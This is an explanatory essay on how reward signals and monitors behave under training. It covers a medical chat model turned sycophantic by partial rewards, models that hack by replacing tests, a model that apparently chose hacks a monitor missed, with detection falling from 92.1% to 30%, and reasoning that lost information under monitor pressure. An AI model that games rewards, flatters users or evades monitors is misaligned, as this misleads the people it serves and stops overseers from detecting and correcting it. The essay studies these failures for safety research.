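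A learner also doesn't interpret the signal. In the medical chat environment, the possible rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and only correct answers earn 1, so an overseer could tell from the reward exactly which answers are correct and treat 0.5 as a failure. Training on the same reward still made the model sycophantic, because a learner treats 0.5 as half a success, and agreeing with the patient earned more than other wrong answers.

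Even perfect labels can fail to prevent hacking if training uses them badly. In one test, Wong and colleagues used the correct labels to remove every hack from the training data but didn't penalise any. Hacking still took over in 4 of 10 runs. Their definition of a hack required a wrong solution, so some responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the data and earned full reward. Test replacement spread from these responses. Unlike a penalty, removing the hacks gave the model no training signal against them.

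*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train an AI very slowly if its scores barely vary across the AI's current outputs. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can then produce better results in the same training time.

The reason is easy to see in a simple case. Suppose the AI chooses output $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, using an adjustable weight for each output in the standard softmax formula. Increasing the weight of $y$ slightly changes the average reward at the rate

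$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar{r}\bigr),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for $y$ and $\bar{r}$ is the current average. Suppose half of its outputs are sound, and a perfect scorer gives 0.51 to sound work and 0.50 to faulty work. The rate for sound work is then $0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.0025$. The original review from the earlier examples, which passes 90% of sound work and 10% of faulty work, gives average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 and a rate of 0.2. It pushes the AI towards sound work 80 times as hard, although it's a garbling of the perfect scorer.

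A designer could fix this case by multiplying the scores. The training method in the Qwen3-4B experiments does something similar by rescaling the rewards within each group of 16 responses. Rescaling can't help if the reward model gives the same score to everything the language model currently produces. Razin and colleagues also show that the variation in a reward model's scores depends on which outputs the language model produces. The same reward model can therefore teach one language model well and another badly, a difference that a single accuracy figure for the reward model doesn't reflect.

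### Which losses are garblings?

When the only states are "hack" and "honest", and the monitor gives one of two verdicts, a lower detection rate with the same false-alarm rate is usually a garbling. The selective monitor's decline from 92.1% to 30% is a garbling because randomly dropping 68% of its original flags and adding flags to about 8% of the work it hadn't flagged would have the same effect. The AI actually caused the decline by choosing which hacks to use, which is a state-dependent distortion, but nobody could tell that from the two overall rates.

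Google's figures don't include how often the reasoning mentioned hacking in honest work, which this test requires. The share of hacks with a mention fell by 28%. If the share of honest work with a mention fell by at most 28%, the later signal is a garbling of the earlier one. If it fell by more, a mention became stronger evidence of a hack, even though more hacks had no mention. For example, if the model originally mentioned hacking in 10% of honest work and later in 2%, the likelihood ratio of a mention would have risen from about 9 to 32, and neither signal would be a garbling of the other.

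To find the cause of a decline in detection, one can split it into two parts. If $m_k$ and $d_k$ are the original shares and detection rates for each kind of hack, and $m'_k$ and $d'_k$ are the later ones, then

$$D' - D = \sum_k (m'_k - m_k)\, d_k + \sum_k m'_k\,(d'_k - d_k).$$

The first sum is the effect of the AI switching to other hacks, and the second is the effect of a change in how the monitor responds to the same hacks. With a judge that reads only text and never changes, the second sum is zero if each text counts as its own kind of hack. With a probe, the second sum may not be zero, so researchers need to run a fixed set of hacks through the model before and after training.

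One of the Qwen3-4B runs shows why the fixed set matters. The model never hacked in that run, but the probe flagged about 60% of its responses at first, all of them false alarms. By the end the probe flagged almost nothing, because the model's internal activity had shifted. The probe's accuracy on the training responses rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, but without any hacks in the run, this doesn't show whether the probe would still have caught one. If it would have, training had improved the signal, which no garbling can do; if not, the signal had become worthless.

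A monitor's accuracy can also fall because the monitor misreads a signal that has lost no information. On the length task, the reasoning still led untrained models to write long responses, so at least part of the failure was misreading. If a new monitor trained on labelled examples from the hacking model recovers the lost accuracy, the information was still there. When the reasoning has shrunk to the same short phrase whatever the program does, it is a constant signal, which is a garbling of every other signal, so no new monitor can recover anything from it.

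In Anwar and colleagues' programming and mathematics tasks, the information in the reasoning and the monitor's accuracy fell together under pressure from the monitor, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. This suggests that the reasoning lost information, and that the monitor wasn't just misreading it. But the reasoning also carries less information about the output when the output becomes predictable from the prompt. If a model gives a negative number for every problem, its reasoning adds little information about whether it will hack. In the Lean task, the correlation was close to zero, so a loss of information doesn't explain the monitor's accuracy there.

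These effects become harder to measure as training succeeds. In the length task, models hacked every time, so they produced no honest work on which to measure false alarms. Yan and Hewitt could estimate the false-alarm rate only from separate models they had trained on the correct reward, and a developer who doesn't know the correct reward can't train such a model.
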